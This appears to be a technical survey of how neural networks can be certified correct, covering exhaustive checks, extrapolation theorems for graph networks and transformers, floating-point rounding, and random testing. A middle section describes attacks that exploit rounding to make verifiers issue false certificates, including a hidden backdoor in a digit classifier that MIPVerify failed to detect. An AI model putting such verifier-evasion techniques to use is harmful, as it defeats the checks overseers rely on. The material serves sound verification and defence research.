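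Certifying two networks for Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, takes 512 checks. The result holds on every board that has at least three cells per side and whose opposite edges join.

A version of the maze network trained on examples, four times as wide as the written one, had no such guarantee. On 10-by-10 mazes, the largest in its training, it got between 98.6 and 99.7 per cent of cells right. On 30-by-30 mazes it got at most 0.15 per cent right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this as compounding error but have no theorem that explains it.

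The gene finder reads DNA in codons, which are groups of three letters, and must return an amino acid for each codon inside a gene. To find which internal states can occur, the checker applies all 64 codons to the initial state, then does the same for every new state it finds. It finds only three states, so it has 192 transitions to check. Every transition gives the right output and leads to one of the three states, which proves the network correct on DNA of any length, provided that genes line up with the groups of three. If the network could reach a new state after every codon, the search would never end.

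A similar search can shorten a proof for inputs of fixed length. The Luhn checksum on payment cards doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and requires the total to be divisible by 10. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total is between 0 and 144. The checker adds one digit at a time to the values entering the network's hidden layer and merges identical cases. It finishes with 145 states, one for each possible total. Checking the network's answer on these states covers all 10¹⁶ strings and takes about a tenth of a second.

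These four certificates use exact whole-number arithmetic, and a separate theorem extends them to the rounded arithmetic of a real computer.

### Training that forces the right algorithm

A trained network rarely has whole-number weights or a short list of states. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a graph network must still implement Bellman–Ford if it performs well enough on a few small graphs and has almost no unnecessary weights.

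Their introductory example has only five parameters, a, b, c, p and q. Given a current distance x(u) at each node, it computes

h(v) = ReLU(p · min over u of ReLU(a x(u) + b w(u, v) + c) + q),

where u ranges over v and its neighbours. With a = b = 2, p = 1/2 and c = q = 0, this is exactly one step of Bellman–Ford. The training set consists of eight paths with one or two edges. If every output on these paths is within ε/20 of the correct value x, then on every graph the output lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε.

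A few tests are enough here because the architecture is small. Each of the two ReLUs is either on or off, so the output on a path follows one of four linear formulas, and the eight paths determine the parameters closely. A larger network could fit the training graphs perfectly and still have a triangular bump in its output between two edge lengths that occur in training.

For larger networks, Nerem and colleagues rule this out by adding a penalty to the training loss, which becomes the average absolute error plus η times the number of nonzero parameters. The network must learn K steps of Bellman–Ford and has L layers, with L at least K. Each layer applies small m-layer ReLU networks before and after taking a minimum over neighbours.

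The training set must include paths with K + 1 edges, at most two of which have nonzero length. The first edge has a length from 0 to 2K, and one other edge has length 0 or 2K + 1. The set must also include a single edge of length 1, a two-edge path, and another small graph that forces K layers to use both node values and edge lengths.

Let M be the total number of reachable nodes in the training graphs, and let P = mL + mK + K. If the loss is within ε of its global minimum, and 0 < ε < η < 1/(2MP), then on every graph the output is between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct K-step distance.

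The proof shows that P nonzero parameters are enough to implement the algorithm exactly, and that no network with fewer can be accurate on the training graphs. The limit on η ensures that using fewer parameters cannot lower the loss if it makes the network inaccurate, because an error of 1/2 at a single node adds 1/(2M) to the average error, which is more than the penalty on all P parameters. Each parameter beyond P adds η to the loss, which is more than ε. A network that meets the conditions therefore has exactly P nonzero parameters. This leaves room for only one number per node and two multipliers per step, and the path graphs force the multipliers to be nearly correct.

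The theorem can serve as a certificate because the global minimum is known. An exact implementation has no error and P nonzero parameters, so the minimum is ηP. Anyone with the weights can compute the loss on the small graphs and compare it with ηP, without knowing how the network was trained.

Counting nonzero parameters doesn't give a training algorithm any slope to follow, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute values in their experiments. They trained two-layer networks on two steps of Bellman–Ford, and report that the loss with this penalty became low enough to meet the theorem's conditions. They then measured the average relative error on larger random graphs, both for two steps and for six steps, which means applying the network three times:

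| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

The guarantee holds for graphs of any size, but only for paths with at most K edges. Longer paths require repeating the network, which weakens the bound. If the current distances are too large by at most a factor of 1 + δ, where δ = Mε, an exact step keeps them within that factor, but the network's own error can multiply them by up to 1 + δ again. With δ = 0.001, covering paths of 1,000 edges takes 500 repetitions of a two-step network, and the error bound grows from 0.1 per cent to about 65 per cent. The network that the language model wrote doesn't have this problem, because its update is exact.

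### Finding the algorithm in the weights

For two steps, two layers and two-layer subnetworks, P is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and searched the trained network for these ten parameters. They fed it corrupted graphs, with all edge lengths set to zero and the source marker reversed, and estimated how much each of its 18,240 connections contributed to the change in output. They then built a circuit, a small part of the network that runs from input to output, from the highest-scoring connections. The circuit had exactly ten parameters, as the theory predicts.

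On test graphs, the circuit alone had a relative error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,871. These results are strong evidence about how the network works, but not a proof for all graphs, because they come from a sample.

The full network performed well on larger graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten parameters did not work on their own until about pass 3,000. In between, the network gave good answers while relying on more parameters than the theorem allows, so a network can perform well on large graphs without meeting the theorem's conditions.

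He and colleagues also trained a network to do two tasks at once, finding distances and deciding whether each node is reachable from the source. It classified reachability correctly on a large test set of unfamiliar graphs, but the circuit showed that it used a shortcut instead of searching the graph for reachable nodes. It computed about 2.65 − 0.29z, where z is its internal value for the distance, and called a node reachable if the result was positive. Unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, so this rule works when real distances are short. A node at the end of a sufficiently long edge would be reachable but have a large z, and the rule would misclassify it. The theorem of Nerem and colleagues does not rule out this error because it covers only the distance task.

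### Other algorithms and their limits

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues reduce the training set for K steps of Bellman–Ford to K + 1 paths. They also replace the count of nonzero parameters with a weighted sum of their absolute values, which training can minimise directly. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the error at a node with K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1).

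The theorem applies only to networks that have exactly K layers and combine only one number from each neighbour. The training graphs' edge lengths and the penalty strength grow exponentially with K. In tests, the error stayed near 0.003 on graphs of 64, 256 and 1,024 nodes.

The more general theorem relies on smoothness. Suppose both the network and the correct algorithm have Lipschitz constant B, for some measure of distance between inputs. If every input is within r of a training example, and the network's error on each example is at most e, then its error on any input is at most e + 2Br. The training penalty limits the network's Lipschitz constant, using an upper bound computed from its weights.

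Finitely many small graphs can be close to graphs of every size. A network with K layers uses only information from within K edges of a node. If it averages over neighbours, a node with one neighbour at 0 and one at 1 receives the same value as a node with a thousand neighbours at each value. Many large graphs are therefore equivalent to small ones for this network.

PageRank, which scores web pages by the scores of the pages linked to them, fits these conditions. Stopping after K steps causes an error of at most ξᴷ on a graph of any size, where ξ is the damping factor. With ξ = 0.85 and K = 50, this is about 0.0003. The theorem also covers some problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag, if the number of items is bounded.

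The theorem doesn't apply to counting a node's neighbours. In a complete graph, where every pair of nodes has an edge, the count can be 1, 2, 3 or any larger number, depending on the graph's size. For the count to change at a limited rate, complete graphs of different sizes must be at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite set of examples can be close to all of them. This doesn't rule out a network learning to count.

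Some tasks are impossible for a given architecture. For example, a standard graph network can't compute shortest paths from an unmarked source, because it may be unable to distinguish the source from other nodes. In one test on 64-node graphs, the error was 0.97 for a network that couldn't use a mark and 0.0035 for one that could.

Wittig and colleagues prove that suitable training examples exist, but for most algorithms, finding them may take too much computation. They give an explicit set for Bellman–Ford. As in the work of Nerem and colleagues, the guarantee holds only once the loss is low, and neither theorem shows that training will reach a low loss.

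### Learning single instructions exactly

Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, prove that training itself succeeds, under different conditions. Each training example is one instruction for a single node, rather than a whole graph, and states what bits the node should produce when a certain block of its memory contains a certain pattern. They average the outputs of many separately trained networks, round each result to 0 or 1, and use the rounded values to update every node.

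The rounding allows exact results over many steps. An output of 0.9 becomes 1 before the next step begins, so small errors disappear instead of multiplying. Averaging enough networks brings the probability that the whole algorithm runs without error as close to 1 as desired.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and at most D neighbours per node. For Bellman–Ford with l-bit numbers, the training set grows in proportion to lD², and the graph can have at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes because each node needs a unique l-bit identifier. Message flooding, which passes a message along edges until every node has it, needs no identifiers and works on graphs of any size, provided no node has more than D neighbours.

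Message flooding was also the only algorithm that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could feasibly train. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy reached 100 per cent once they averaged enough networks. The experiments needed far fewer networks than the theoretical bounds, which require thousands even when l or D is below ten. They used a formula for the infinitely wide case to test the design without the rounding. Accuracy then fell as the graphs grew from 3 to 15 nodes, while the full design made no errors.

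### How long must a test string be?

A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. If two automata with at most n states each disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most 2n − 2.

To prove this, we combine the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, and put two states in the same group if the automata give the same answers from them on every string of length at most k. For k = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting states. (If there were only one, the automata would always agree.) Raising k by one either splits at least one group or changes nothing, and if it changes nothing, no larger k will split a group either. Since there can be at most 2n groups, at most 2n − 2 splits can follow the first grouping. So if the two starting states are ever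 separated, this happens by k = 2n − 2.

For example, suppose one automaton accepts strings of odd length, which takes two states, and the other accepts strings of length 1, 4, 7 and so on, which takes three. They agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2, and first differ at length 3. With n = 3, the theorem guarantees a difference by length 4.

The limit on the number of states is necessary. An automaton with enough states to count to a million can agree with a correct one on every string of up to a million letters, then reject every longer string.

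Even with a length limit, the number of strings can be enormous. With two letters, there are 524,287 strings of length at most 18 for n = 10, and about 6 × 10²⁹ of length at most 98 for n = 50. If we can inspect both automata, we can instead run them side by side and record which pairs of states occur together. For n = 50 there are at most 50² = 2,500 pairs, and if no recorded pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one, the automata always agree. The search that certified the gene finder works in much the same way.

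### Transformers that round their attention

Some transformers have a similar length bound. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers transformers that round every operation to a fixed set of numbers, use no position information, and let each token attend only to earlier ones. It proves that if two such transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. So if a specification can be written as such a transformer, the strings up to length C are a sufficient test set.

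The proof represents the comparison between the two transformers as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Suppose the transformers disagree on a long string. We can delete every letter that leaves the automaton's state unchanged. On the shorter string, the automaton passes through the same states in the same order, so the transformers still disagree. The shorter string's length is at most the largest number of times the automaton can change state, and C is an upper bound on that number.

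Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use whichever is smaller. One is

C = r(L₁D₁F^(h₁+1) + L₂D₂F^(h₂+1)) + 1,

where L is the number of layers in each transformer, D its width, h the width of one attention head, F the number of values that the number format can represent, and r a constant that depends on the format. The other uses the size of the alphabet instead of the width.

The first formula gives very large numbers. With 16 representable values and heads of width 4, F^(h+1) is 16⁵, or about a million. With 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, it is about 10³¹³. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict how the required length grows, not a realistic length for a particular model.

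Some transformers can only be certified with long test strings, so better proofs can't make the bound small in every case. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, point out that a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. A transformer that rejects everything agrees with it on all strings shorter than 2ᵖ. For p = 16, they first disagree at length 65,536, and for p = 32 at about 4.3 billion. The paper also proves that for transformers that round inside attention, the length needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and that exponential length is enough.

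### Transformers that count exactly

A transformer that rounds outside attention but not inside it can compare exact counts, such as the numbers of a's and b's, in strings of any length. Yang and colleagues prove that there is no computable bound on how long the test strings must be to certify these transformers, even those with two layers.

Yang and colleagues show this by encoding equations as strings. For the equation x · y = z, the string for 2 · 3 = 6 is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY, which contains two x's, three y's and six z's in total. The capital letters help the transformer check the pattern by counting. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. By joining such pieces, they turn any polynomial equation into a transformer that accepts some string if and only if the equation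 has a solution in whole numbers.

Suppose a program could compute a sufficient test length from the size of a transformer. We could then check whether a transformer rejects every string by comparing it with one that does, on all strings up to that length. This would let us decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved no program can do.

A sufficient string length still exists for each size, because there are only finitely many transformers of that size and any two that differ do so on some string. But no algorithm can calculate that length for every size. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because a verifier that could always decide whether two of these transformers agree could also decide whether the equations have solutions.

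More restricted classes do have computable bounds. Yang and colleagues report that *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) gives bounds for C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can do by counting earlier positions. For one-layer programs, the bound is a polynomial in the largest constant in the program. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, strings up to a length proportional to the square of that constant are enough. For a restricted kind of two-layer program, the bound is exponential. The restriction excludes comparisons such as "at most four more a's than b's", so these programs can't recognise correctly matched brackets nested up to a fixed depth.

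Even when some test strings must be long, it isn't always necessary to test every string up to that length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that for one-layer programs, and for those equivalent to transformers that round their attention, the number of strings needed is exponential in the size of the shortest correct program. Testing every string up to an exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of strings.

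### Random strings of the right length

Henry and colleagues also study testing on random strings. Suppose two transformers that round their attention disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to some length K. If K is large enough, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. Longer strings therefore don't need to be sampled, but the transformers may still disagree on a small fraction of strings.

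The required K depends on how quickly the comparison automaton reaches a state it never leaves. In the worst case, only one letter of the alphabet moves it forward at each stage. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 20, a random string of 20 letters takes the automaton through all 20 moves with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With 40 letters, the probability rises to 0.56. In the bound that Henry and colleagues prove for training on random strings, doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000.

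They compared this prediction with ordinary trained transformers on three kinds of task, such as deciding whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. On test strings five times as long as those in training, networks trained on a few long strings often did better than networks trained on many short ones with the same total number of letters. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and at that precision the guaranteed length is far greater than that of any string in the experiment. The results support the predicted trade-off between the length and number of training strings, but they don't certify any of the trained networks.

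## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Most of the proofs so far treat weights, inputs and intermediate results as exact real numbers. A computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so the network that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference is usually tiny, but it can break the laws that make a few tests sufficient, and an attacker can make it large.

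### A maximum that comes out wrong

Float32 stores a number as a sign, 24 significant binary digits and a power of two. It can represent every whole number from −2²⁴ to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it can represent only the even numbers, and the computer rounds anything else to the nearest one. If two are equally near, it chooses the one whose last stored digit is 0.

Rounding can make the formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) give the wrong answer, as it does when a = −16,777,216 and b = 1. The exact difference b − a is 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216. ReLU leaves this unchanged, and adding a gives 0, but the correct maximum is 1.

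The formula therefore no longer commutes with thresholds. Thresholding the inputs at 1 gives 0 and 1, and the formula then returns 1, but thresholding its original output gives 0. The formula is also no longer monotone. With the same a and b = 3, the difference 16,777,219 rounds up to 16,777,220, so the formula returns 4. If we raise a by one, the difference is exactly 16,777,218 and the output drops to 3.

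A true comparator has neither problem. It compares two stored numbers and copies them to its outputs without rounding, so the zero-one principle holds on the computer just as it does in exact arithmetic.

Networks without negative weights also keep their guarantee under rounding. Rounding to the nearest representable number is a non-decreasing function, so multiplying by a non-negative weight, adding, and applying ReLU all remain non-decreasing after rounding. The corner rule therefore holds for the outputs the computer actually produces, provided it adds the terms in the same order on every input.

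That condition matters because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1, but adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. For the same reason, a network that adds up its tokens is no longer exactly permutation-invariant. If the order can vary but each output is always within ε of its exact value, the corner rule still works with an allowance of 2ε.

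### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to contradict proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took image classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and randomly adjusted the pixels by up to 0.0000002 until rounding errors altered it.

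Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The implementation that uses Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The tested images were at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the result is not an error rate for ordinary certificates. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, could not prove any of the darkened digits stable, so it gave no false certificates for them. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard also had to design the network's weights.

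An attacker who chooses the weights can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is 10¹⁷. Even in float64, which has 53 significant binary digits, ω + 1 rounds back to ω. The sum is therefore 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, and 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first. The network added the 1 last, but MIPVerify's solver behaved as if the sum were 0.

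Zombori and colleagues used this unit as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, and the specification allowed changes of up to 0.1, so every image had a permitted change that triggered the backdoor. MIPVerify should therefore have reported an error rate of 100 per cent, but it reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

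Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This doesn't affect accuracy, but the two large weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this turns the backdoor off permanently. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3 per cent of the test images. They expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

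Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that attackers can also exploit the order of operations in deployment. A network built around a sum like ω − ω + 1 could behave well on the machine where an inspector tests it and badly on another.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) compared ordinary and manipulated networks using a certifier whose code is formally verified. The certifier assumes, however, that the network runs in real arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched these classifiers at the standard sizes of change and found no false certificates.

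Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But the large numbers had magnified the rounding errors about a million times, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. In similar experiments on two other datasets, at least 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. So the certificates for the ordinary networks held up only because the rounding errors happened to be small, and the certifier never checks that they are.

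### When float32 makes no errors

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that most of their networks never round. Their theorem applies when all inputs and weights are short binary fractions, such as 3/8. For example, if the inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/4, its weights are multiples of 1/8, and its added constants are multiples of 1/32, then every product and sum is a multiple of 1/32. We call 1/32 the layer's grid step. In general, the step is 2⁻ᵉ for some whole number e, which can differ between layers.

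The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for every layer:

- For every unit and every input in the domain, the absolute values of the products and the added constant sum to at most 2²⁴ grid steps.
- The exponent e lies between −103 and 149.

The first condition ensures that any partial sum, in any order, is a whole number of steps, and at most 2²⁴ of them. Float32 can represent every such sum exactly, so rounding doesn't change it. The second condition keeps the grid within float32's range. The smallest positive float32 number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so float32 can't represent a finer grid. At e = −103, the largest permitted sum is 2²⁴ × 2¹⁰³ = 2¹²⁷, and twice that would overflow.

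ReLU and maximum never round, so each layer passes exact values to the next, and the float32 network equals the exact one on the whole domain. Running the network on every input proves by itself only that it is correct for the order of additions this computer used, but the theorem extends that proof to every order.

The failed maximum above misses the first condition by one step, because |a| + |b| is 16,777,217. The written networks are well inside the limit, with a largest sum of 1,297,920 steps in the day-of-week network and 8,197 in the shortest-path network. In the maze network, the sum can grow by up to 12 steps per round, so the guarantee for mazes of any size holds in float32 for up to 1,398,101 rounds.

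The theorem also supplies the missing argument for the 16-wire sorting network made of ReLUs. Suppose the network's inputs are whole numbers from 0 to B. A comparator with inputs a and b computes r = ReLU(b − a) and passes on a + r and b − r. The absolute values of the terms in either expression sum to at most 2B. A unit in the next layer may subtract one such expression from another, which raises the sum to at most 4B. This is within the limit if B is at most 2²² = 4,194,304. The binary tests therefore prove that the network, run in float32, sorts every list of whole numbers from 0 to 4,194,304.

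The proof requires every multiplication and addition to use float32 or a wider format, with rounding to the nearest number and no replacement of very small numbers by zero. Several common settings that speed up networks violate this:

- TF32 matrix units shorten each number to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying.
- Autocast switches some operations to a 16-bit format automatically.
- Fast-math options let the compiler rearrange calculations, which can move them into lower precision.
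- Winograd and FFT convolution compute with transformed values, so their partial sums are not the ones that the theorem covers.

In the shortest-path network, the source starts at 4,096, and a neighbour at distance 5 should receive 4,091. The 16-bit format float16 can represent only even numbers in this range, so it stores 4,091 as 4,092, and the network returns a distance of 4 instead of 5. On a 40-cell corridor, the maze network makes its first error after 684 rounds in float16 and after 88 in bfloat16, which has only eight significant bits.

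### Bounding the errors that remain

Many weights are not short binary fractions. For example, 0.01 has no exact binary form, and trained weights usually use all 24 digits, so their products need more. For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error layer by layer. Let h be the exact output of the previous layer and ε the bound on its error. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new bound is

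ε′ = |W| ε + γ (|W| (|h| + ε) + |b|), where γ = nu / (1 − nu).

Here n is the number of inputs to a unit plus one, and u = 2⁻²⁴ is the largest relative error of one rounding. The first term is the error carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the rounding error added in this layer. If the exact output differs from a decision threshold by more than the final bound, the float32 network makes the same decision as the exact network, whatever the order of addition.

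Their network for Roman numerals uses weights such as 0.01. Rounding errors occur only in its last layer, which adds 33 terms. If the absolute values of those terms sum to 4,000, for example, the rounding error is at most about 0.008. The full calculation shows that the network's output is within 0.0088 of the correct value for every numeral from 1 to 3,999. Rounding the output to a whole number removes any error below 0.5, which is about 57 times this bound.

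The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. Of the $1.90 error bound for the tax network, about two cents come from the weights and the rest is an allowance for rounding. With the order of additions the software actually used, the error at whole-dollar incomes never exceeded 18 cents.

Murray extends this kind of bound from single inputs to whole regions. A classifier's margin is the score of its chosen class minus the score of a rival. In real arithmetic, a margin with Lipschitz constant L falls by at most Lr within distance r of the input. The rounded network has no such constant, because rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and adds two allowances for rounding:

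computed margin > Lr + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ covers the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ covers the largest rounding error at any input within distance r. If the inequality holds for every rival, no input within that distance can change the computed classification. The method also has to prove that no calculation overflows for any input in the region.

The new certifier rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found, and still takes milliseconds per input. On most datasets, the stricter test certifies slightly fewer inputs. The drop is larger on the colour photographs, but comparing the float32 run with a float64 run tightens the bounds and recovers most of the lost certifications. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified.

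Another remedy is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a layer's inputs to multiples of s and its weights to multiples of t, with st more than twice the largest possible rounding error. The exact result is then a multiple of st, and rounding the computed result to the nearest such multiple recovers it. The bound on the error can be very loose, so one proof could cover many implementations.

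### Is finite arithmetic harder to verify?

Having only finitely many inputs doesn't make verification easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that finding a violation of a specification made of linear inequalities is NP-complete in finite-width arithmetic, as it is for real numbers. Proving that there is no violation is therefore co-NP-complete in both cases.

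The answer can change for bit-vector specifications, which refer to individual bits. For example, linear inequalities can't directly express "the last bit of the output is 0". *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) showed that verification with such specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe some of these problems are harder than anything in NP or co-NP.

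Alsmann and colleagues show that this result depends on how the problem states the number of bits. If the weights are already in the format the network will use, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-vector specifications. In the harder case, the weights are exact fractions and the number of bits is given separately. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and a counterexample may be too long to write down.

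In this case, they prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. If the exponent width can also vary, the exact difficulty is unknown. For a finished network in a 16-bit or 32-bit format, the relevant result is NP-completeness.

### Large networks in low precision

Large networks often run in 16-bit formats, where worst-case bounds quickly become useless. Murray's bound on the error in a sum of n terms is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. With 4,096 terms, this factor is about 0.0002 in float32 but about 6.4 in float16. Murray found certification in float16 infeasible even for the much smaller networks in the experiments. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in float32 reduces this error, though a proof then has to model that hardware.

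Parallel processors also split a sum into parts and combine them in an order that can change from run to run. Ten terms can be grouped in more than 34 million ways. A bound that holds for any order must allow for the worst one, while an exact simulation covers only one order. According to *TAO* (2025), software that forces reproducible results exists, but it is slower and takes considerable engineering effort.

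*TAO* instead allows results to differ slightly between machines. If two parties' results differ by more than a set tolerance, its protocol traces the dispute to a single operation and checks it. This can show that somebody ran the agreed network on a given input, but not that the network meets a specification on all inputs.

Neither of the two main approaches above covers transformers yet. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't certify any, and Murray's theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, which excludes the exponentials in softmax.

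## What can random tests show about the assumptions?

When nobody can prove that a network is monotone or linear, people usually check the assumption on random inputs instead. Passing these checks bounds how often the assumption fails. That isn't enough for a certificate, which may depend on the network's output at one particular input. This problem can be solved for linear functions, but generally not for monotone ones.

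### What a clean run proves

Suppose a check fails on a fraction p of all inputs. Then N independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if all N inputs pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 20,000 passes, the limit is 0.015 per cent.

On the 16,777,216 sequences of four tokens, that limit still allows about 2,500 wrong answers. If only one sequence is wrong, 20,000 random tests have about a 0.12 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance requires about 50 million random tests, about three times as many as testing every sequence once, because random draws often repeat sequences already tested.

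The confidence level describes the test procedure, not any particular network. A network with a failure rate of 3/N passes one time in twenty. If a developer trains twenty such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, so a developer who retrains until a network passes can easily end up with a bad one.

The limit also holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. Uniformly random 784-pixel images look like noise, and testing a network on noise puts no limit on how often it fails on handwritten digits.

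### Faults that 20,000 inputs missed

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often random tests miss a fault, using four of the networks that their language model wrote. They made 200 altered copies of each network by changing one weight at a time: setting it to zero, reversing its sign, or adding or subtracting 1. The certificates settled every case and showed that 567 of the 800 copies were no longer exact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these, or 7.4 per cent:

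| Network | Faulty copies | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Address routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card checksum | 51 | 12 |

The routing network reads a 32-bit address and picks an output port from its leading bits. Some routes cover only a small part of the address space. One that depends on 20 leading bits covers about one address in a million, so a test of 20,000 random addresses has only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching it. The checksum has rare cases too. Only one of its 10¹⁶ strings, sixteen zeros, has a total of 0, so random tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects only that total.

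The missed faults don't contradict the 3/N rule. A copy that fails on one address in a million has a very low failure rate, even though it fails every time for anyone whose address is on the broken route.

### Testing for monotonicity

Computer scientists have studied how many random tests it takes to check monotonicity. They call a function on strings of n zeros and ones ε-far from monotone if every monotone function disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of the strings. A property tester only has to distinguish monotone functions from ε-far ones, and may give either answer on functions that are neither.

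The simplest test, the edge test, picks a random string and a random position in it, then compares the function's output with a 0 in that position to its output with a 1 there. If the output is lower with the 1, the function is not monotone.

To see how many pairs the test needs, suppose the output falls on V of the pairs. We can make the function monotone by going through the positions one at a time and swapping the two outputs of every falling pair in the current position. These swaps never increase the number of falling pairs in any other position, as we can check on squares of four strings, so we make at most V swaps and change at most 2V outputs. If the function is ε-far from monotone, 2V is at least ε2ⁿ. There are n2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, so the output falls on at least a fraction ε/n of them.

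By the same calculation as before, testing about 3n/ε random pairs finds a fall 95 per cent of the time. For 784 inputs and ε = 0.01, that is 235,200 pairs. The edge test can't do much better in general. The function 1 − x₁ is as far from monotone as a function can be, but only pairs that differ in the first position show a fall, and those are one pair in 784.

Later testers compare strings that are further apart. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (2026) describes the best known of these, the path tester. If the second string has 28 more ones than the first, the pair exposes 1 − x₁ about 28 times as often. But a distant pair can also miss a fall in the output if a rise between the two strings cancels it, so no single distance suits every function. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved that about √n/ε² queries are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. For small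 ε, this can be more than the edge test needs. With n = 784 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, √n/ε² is 280,000, while the edge test's n/ε is 78,400.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* that the dependence on n is nearly the best possible, even for testers that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. In their proof, they choose one secret input and divide the strings into a huge number of small regions, so that two queries in the same region can rarely differ in many more than √n positions. The monotone functions are constant within each region, while the others rise with the secret input in some regions and fall with it in the rest. A tester can't tell the two kinds apart until it has made two queries in the same region that differ in the secret input, which takes about √n queries.

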